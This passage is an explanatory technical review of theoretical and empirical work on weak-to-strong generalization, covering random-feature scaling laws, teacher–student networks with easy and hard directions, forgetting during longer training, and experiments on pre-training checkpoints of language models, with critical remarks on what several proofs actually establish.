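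The squared-error limit does not cover students that start training from pre-trained output weights. If the function such a student starts with is already good, the student's error can be arbitrarily far below its teacher's. Medvedev and colleagues compare this to a Chinese-speaking student being taught to pronounce Chinese colleagues' names by a teacher who speaks no Chinese. Fine-tuning a language model usually starts from its pre-trained weights, so the limit may not apply to experiments like OpenAI's.

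### Later results on random features

Later work closed the gap between 1.49 and 2 for ReLU networks on some targets. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, derived formulas for both models' errors at every stopping time. They show that the student's error can be on the order of the square of the teacher's error when the target is a single spherical harmonic, a wave pattern on the sphere with a fixed degree of complexity. For a target of degree two and a teacher with d³ units, the teacher's error shrinks like 1/d and the student's like 1/d². The result still depends on Gaussian universality and on the formulas closely matching the random networks, as they did in simulations.

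Their analysis also shows when the square is unattainable. A target that mixes degrees can require incompatible stopping times. In one example, the target is mostly of degree two with a tiny part of degree four, and the teacher is large enough to learn both. By the time the student has learned the tiny part, it has also started to copy the teacher's degree-four errors, and the best exponent is 5/3. In another example, the teacher is too small to learn the degree-four part, and the student improves on the teacher by at most a constant factor, however long it trains. Oliveira and Paquette conclude that a student can suppress variation from the teacher's random units but cannot recover what the teacher could not represent.

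Real teachers also have limited, noisy data. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* covers this case, using ridge penalties instead of early stopping and a limited number of units for both models. If a poor choice of penalty or width causes noise to dominate the teacher's error, a suitable student always has a better scaling law than the teacher. Even when the teacher's error does not fall at all with more data, the student can reach the best rate that any method can achieve on such problems.

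But if the teacher's penalty and width are both optimal, no student can improve the exponent. In Medvedev and colleagues' result, the "optimally trained" teacher is optimal only for a fixed, small number of units. When noise dominates and teacher-labelled data are unlimited, the student improves the scaling law only if it has fewer units than the teacher, because its small size acts as regularization.

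### Mismatched features in real models

Teacher and student language models usually learn different features. *Discrepancies Are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how such differences can help. It analyses linear regression without a penalty. Each model's features span a low-dimensional space that is rich enough for the task, so noise causes most of the error. In directions that both models use, the student inherits the teacher's noise. In directions that only the teacher uses, the noise shrinks to a fraction equal to the dimension of the student's space divided by the number of teacher labels. With 50 dimensions and 1,000 labels, 5% of the noise in those directions remains. Experiments on image and language tasks supported the analysis.

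*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, considers the opposite mismatch, where the student could learn something that the teacher cannot. The more the true labels depend on what only the student can learn, the further the student falls short of its potential, because the teacher's labels contain no information about it. Oliveira and Paquette reach a similar conclusion about components that a teacher is too small to represent.

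Moniri and Hassani note that both analyses assume negligible bias, whereas their own formulas cover cases where the penalties remove much of the signal. But nobody can calculate ζ without knowing β\*. Xue and colleagues use the two models' internal representations to derive a measure that needs no true labels. It predicted trends in student performance in experiments on molecules and on five language tasks with 52 language models.

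## A student that learns the easy part from the teacher and keeps the hard part

In the weighted ridge setting, pre-training gave the student partial information about the whole answer. In Moniri and Hassani's third setting, pre-training supplies only the part that the teacher cannot learn, and the student must learn the rest from the teacher's labels. The teacher and student are both small neural networks whose features change during training, as they do in OpenAI's full fine-tuning.

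Moniri and Hassani's running example is a conversation in an unfamiliar language. Logical reasoning is hard to acquire but useful in many tasks, while vocabulary and grammar are conceptually simple but specific to the language. A large model with broad pre-training may already reason well, and a small model fine-tuned on the language has learned its grammar. The small model can teach the large one the grammar, provided the large one doesn't lose its ability to reason.

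### Why one part is easy and the other hard

Each skill corresponds to a direction in the space of inputs, and learning the skill means finding that direction. The label is a sum of two parts:

y = σe(x·βe) + σh(x·βh)

Here βe and βh are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and σe and σh are fixed functions of a single number. The inputs follow the same bell curve as before, and the labels have no noise.

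How hard a direction is to find depends on the information exponent of its function. When z follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, almost any function of z is a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials, which begin with a constant, z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z and are uncorrelated with one another. The information exponent is the degree of the first nonconstant term with a nonzero coefficient, so it is 1 for z and 2 for z² − 1. Moniri and Hassani assume that σe has exponent 1 and σh a higher one.

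The exponent matters because the first gradient step on a randomly initialized network responds almost entirely to straight-line trends. It moves every neuron's weights along one vector, the average of the inputs weighted by their labels:

g = (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ

The component of g along a direction is the average of the label times z, the input's coordinate in that direction. Suppose σe(z) = z and σh(z) = z² − 1. Along βe, the average tends to the mean of z², which is 1. Along βh, it tends to the mean of z(z² − 1) = z³ − z, which is 0. The function z² − 1 has the same value at z = 2 and z = −2, and likewise for every such pair, so inputs on the two sides move the weights in opposite directions and cancel. With 2,000 examples, the component along βh is just a chance error of about 0.07.

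The hard direction is still present in the data, and more training can find it. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) give the standard sample sizes for gradient descent that uses a fresh example at each step. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it needs about d examples when the exponent p is 2, and d^(p−1) when p is above 2. At d = 500, that is 250,000 examples for p = 3 and 125 million for p = 4. So a teacher learning z² − 1 misses the hard direction because it takes only one step. With a higher exponent, more steps would not be enough unless the teacher also had far more data.

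### One step for the teacher, one for the student

Both networks have the form f(x) = a·σ(Wx). Each row of W holds one neuron's input weights, σ is the activation function and a holds the output weights. Training changes only W. The number of neurons grows in proportion to d.

The teacher starts with random input weights of variance 1/d and takes one gradient step on the true labels. Its loss is minus the average of y·f(x), so it falls as the outputs become more correlated with the labels. The step adds a multiple of gt, the label-weighted average of the teacher's inputs, to each neuron's input weights, in proportion to the neuron's output weight. This gives the teacher a component along βe and none along βh (Proposition 10). In the example above, with four examples per dimension, gt has a correlation of about 0.76 with βe.

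The teacher then labels ns new inputs. Each label is very close to the output of the teacher's random starting network plus a multiple of x·gt. The labels therefore contain the straight-line trend of the easy part but no information about βh.

The student's first layer already contains the hard direction, because Moniri and Hassani assume that it learned βh by pre-training on many tasks that share it. After one gradient step on the teacher's labels, its weights are

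Ws = W̄s + τ ā βhᵀ + ηs as gsᵀ + a vanishing remainder

up to a constant that depends on the activation function. The first term is the random part of the starting weights. The second is the pre-trained spike, in which τ sets the strength and the unit vector ā distributes it over the neurons. The third is what the student learns from its teacher: gs is the average of the new inputs weighted by the teacher's labels, as is the student's output weights and ηs the step size. Since gs has a component along βe, the student now has both directions, and this is Theorem 11.

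### What the theorem proves

The paper states both results too loosely. Proposition 10 says that the length of Wtβh, the teacher's weights along the hard direction, tends to zero. This is literally false because the random starting weights have a positive length along every direction, and training does not remove it. With as many neurons as input dimensions, this length is 1. A training step that adds a component of length 1 along the easy direction βe raises the length there to about 1.41 and leaves the length along βh at 1.

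Theorem 11 shows that the student's weights have positive length along both directions, but this would also be true of a random network with no pre-training or training. The proofs are more useful because they establish how the updates change the weights. The teacher's step adds βe but not βh, and the student's step adds βe and leaves the spike in place.

The spike survives largely because the student takes only one step of limited size. The correlation loss also helps, because its gradient has no term proportional to the student's own output. Squared error would add that term, which pushes the student to drop anything the teacher's labels lack. Moniri and Hassani acknowledge that training too long on the teacher's labels can make the student forget βh, and they compare their single step to early stopping.

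A larger gap is that the theorem concerns weights and does not compare test errors. In the example, the labels have variance 3, of which the hard part accounts for 2. A teacher that knew the easy part perfectly would have an error of 2, and a student could beat it only if its output partly followed z² − 1 along βh. Having βh in the first layer does not ensure this. If τ is a fixed number and the spike is spread evenly over many neurons, the spike changes each neuron's input only slightly, and the student's output is almost linear in x·βh. A hard function has no linear part by definition, so a linear dependence on x·βh does not reduce the error. A much stronger spike could produce the necessary curvature, but the theorem does not require one.

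The student is also unlikely to beat the teacher on the easy part. It estimates βe from a second random sample labelled by an already noisy teacher, so its estimate is worse than the teacher's. Its advantage has to come from the hard part, which generally means fitting new output weights, but the teacher's labels contain no signal for fitting them. Moniri and Hassani ran simulations only for their two linear settings, so they offer no numerical evidence that this student has a lower error than its teacher.

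The mechanism is still plausible for language models, where a student may be able to reason before fine-tuning. But OpenAI's teachers were also pre-trained, so they differed less from their students than the theory's randomly initialized teacher differs from its knowledgeable student.

### Longer training and forgetting

A student can also learn a hard skill during weak-to-strong training, without any pre-training, and then lose it. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, studied a two-class task in which each input has three patches. One patch is noise, and each of the others contains an easy or a hard signal. The hard signal can appear with either sign in the same class. The teacher, a linear convolutional network, applies the same weights to each patch and adds the results, so the two signs cancel, much as the two sides of z² − 1 do. It is right half the time on inputs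 with only hard signals. The student has a layer of ReLU units and can use different units for the two signs.

The student learns the hard signal from inputs that contain both an easy and a hard signal. The teacher labels these inputs correctly by using the easy signal, so the hard signal appears with a correct label in the student's training data. This cannot happen in Moniri and Hassani's model, where x·βe and x·βh are independent and a label based on one contains no information about the other. So whether the student must learn the hard skill in pre-training depends on the data. If easy and hard signals often occur together, a teacher that has learned only the easy ones may be enough for the student to learn the hard ones.

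Oh and colleagues prove different results for scarce and plentiful labels:

- When labels are scarce, the student eventually fits all of them, including the wrong ones. Its test error is still close to zero if the number of labels is above a certain threshold. Below a threshold of the same order, its error is at least 0.12 times the share of hard-only inputs, while the teacher's is about half that share.
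- When labels are plentiful, there is an early point in training at which the student predicts the true label of every training input, even those the teacher got wrong, and its test error is close to zero.

Continued training can undo the second result. In a simulation where 30% of inputs had only hard signals, the teacher's accuracy was 85.1%. A student with 20,000 labels reached nearly perfect test accuracy, then got worse as it fitted the teacher's mistakes. Oh and colleagues have no proof of this decline, but they suggest that once the student fits the correctly labelled examples, those examples contribute little to the gradient, and the mislabelled hard examples account for most of it. With 2,000 labels, the student beat its teacher even after fitting every label.

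They saw a similar pattern with pairs of handwritten digits, some of them dimmed to 2% of their brightness as the hard signals. When trained on 500 labels, the student averaged 84.6% accuracy, below the teacher's 86.1%. With 1,000 labels, the student was ahead, at 88.3% to 85.9%, but with 2,500 its lead was smaller, at 86.6% to 85.9%. Accuracy varied by up to four points between runs, so these results are only weak evidence that the lead shrinks with more labels.

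These results support Moniri and Hassani's warning about long training, but this student forgets something it learned earlier from the teacher's labels. A pre-trained skill might be easier or harder to forget.

Limiting the number of labels is another way to prevent complete imitation. Zeinalpour and Najafi, whose linear students can outperform their teachers even after training to convergence, also studied random-feature students with more features than their teachers. They found that the scarcer resource, labels or student features, determines how much of the teacher's error the student filters out. When labels are scarcer, the student outperforms the teacher only with an intermediate number of them. When features are scarcer, the student must exceed a minimum width to do so, and extra labels help. They point to a large study of distillation in language models, in which adding teacher labels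 eventually eliminated the student's gain.

Their students start with no knowledge, so the theory does not cover whether a pre-trained skill survives training. In a linear model, though, the same geometry would protect one, because gradient descent can change the coefficients only within the space spanned by the training inputs. With half as many labels as dimensions, about half the squared length of the pre-trained coefficients would stay unchanged, however long training lasted.

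### Keeping old features over many steps

Awano and Suzuki address the single-step limit. Their reward function is a sum of several tasks, each depending on its own direction, and the student is a two-layer network with a separate group of neurons for each task. The teacher is a small network specialized in one target task. Pre-training gives the student an s-dimensional space that contains the target direction, but not the direction itself. The student already has features for the other tasks, which play the role of the hard part in Moniri and Hassani's model.

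Moniri and Hassani prove that about s^1.5 training steps, ignoring logarithms, align a constant fraction of the target neurons with the target direction. This number does not depend on d, because nearly all the student's training inputs lie in the smaller space. The neurons for other tasks approximately keep their directions, as long as they start with little overlap with the target space and their tasks either have many more neurons than the target or count for less in the reward. The task the teacher passes on need not be easy, since in this model it can have an exponent above 2.

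In the paper's account of ordinary supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, neurons for tasks similar to the target turn toward the target direction before the target neurons have learned it, and the student loses the old features. In a simulation with d = 1,024, s = 128 and a correlation of 0.3 between two task directions, the weak-to-strong student's well-initialized target neurons reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the target direction within 10,000 steps, while its neurons for the other task kept an alignment near 1.0 with their own direction. Under ordinary fine-tuning, the other task's neurons reached an alignment of about 0.8 with the wrong direction, and the target neurons had still not converged after 20 million steps.

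Weak-to-strong training and fine-tuning differ in their inputs and in how they transform the labels, as well as in the labels themselves, so comparing them doesn't show that weak labels preserve skills better than true ones. The weak-to-strong student trains on inputs from its own distribution, concentrated on the target task, while the fine-tuned student's inputs vary equally in all directions. The preservation result also covers a nearly perfect teacher, so accurate labels on the same inputs would protect the old features too. The more practical lesson is therefore about the choice of inputs. Awano and Suzuki note that other algorithms with explicit regularization could probably avoid the forgetting.

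Awano and Suzuki, like Moniri and Hassani, prove results about features and not about test error. On the target task, their guarantee for the student's alignment is no better than the teacher's, so the student is stronger only in that it keeps features for other tasks. They also point out that the usual next step, fitting the output weights by ridge regression, would drive the weights for those other tasks to zero, because the teacher's labels contain almost no information about them. The student would still have its old features but would no longer use them. Awano and Suzuki propose a penalty for moving the output layer away from its pre-trained values, but leave the analysis to future work.

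### How much pre-training the student needs

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models the pre-training itself, which Moniri and Hassani take as given in both their linear and nonlinear settings. The task has a single hidden direction and an information exponent of at least 3. The inputs vary most along a direction that is correlated with the hidden one. Pre-training consists of principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variance in unlabelled data.

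Without pre-training, the student learns essentially nothing from a number of examples proportional to d, even if the labels are true. Pre-training can start the student inside a region around the correct direction where gradient steps move it closer. Yao and colleagues prove that the student then stays in this region with high probability, and they bound its average distance from the correct direction after any number of steps. Their worst-case calculations for three activation functions guarantee a region only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees wide, although in simulations it extended to about 50 degrees.

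The bound does not show that the labels help the student overtake its teacher, although Yao and colleagues present it as a proof that pre-training makes weak-to-strong generalization possible. The teacher's direction minimizes the student's training loss, so the gradient there is zero. By their inequality for the region, a teacher inside it therefore has a squared distance from the truth of at most φ²/μ², where φ measures the teacher's bias and μ the strength of the pull toward the truth. The student's bound never falls below 2φ²/μ², so it cannot show that the student beats such a teacher. If the teacher is outside the region, the student ends up closer to the truth than the teacher, but it was already closer when training began. The proof shows that the student needed the teacher only to help it choose between the pre-trained direction and its opposite.

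The simulations are better evidence. Students with a good starting direction quickly became more accurate than the teacher, then slowly drifted back toward its level of error over 2,000 steps. Students with a poor start never surpassed it. The drift is the kind of forgetting that Moniri and Hassani warn about, in which the student loses a better direction as it moves toward the teacher's worse one.

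Yao and colleagues also tested checkpoints saved during the pre-training of two open language models, 154 from Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B, as students of one-billion-parameter teachers. The tasks were to judge which chatbot answers people would find helpful or harmless. The earliest checkpoints failed to beat their teachers. Later ones did, and their accuracy then levelled off and fluctuated. A checkpoint's pre-training loss was a worse predictor of its success than how well a simple linear classifier could read the answer from its features.

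This is good evidence that pre-training matters in language models, but it isn't necessary everywhere, since random-feature networks and Oh and colleagues' convolutional students can beat their teachers without it. The checkpoint experiments also trained only a linear head on frozen features, so the students could not lose what they had learned in pre-training. They did not test whether a language model that updates all its weights would keep its hard skills while learning easy ones from a weaker teacher.
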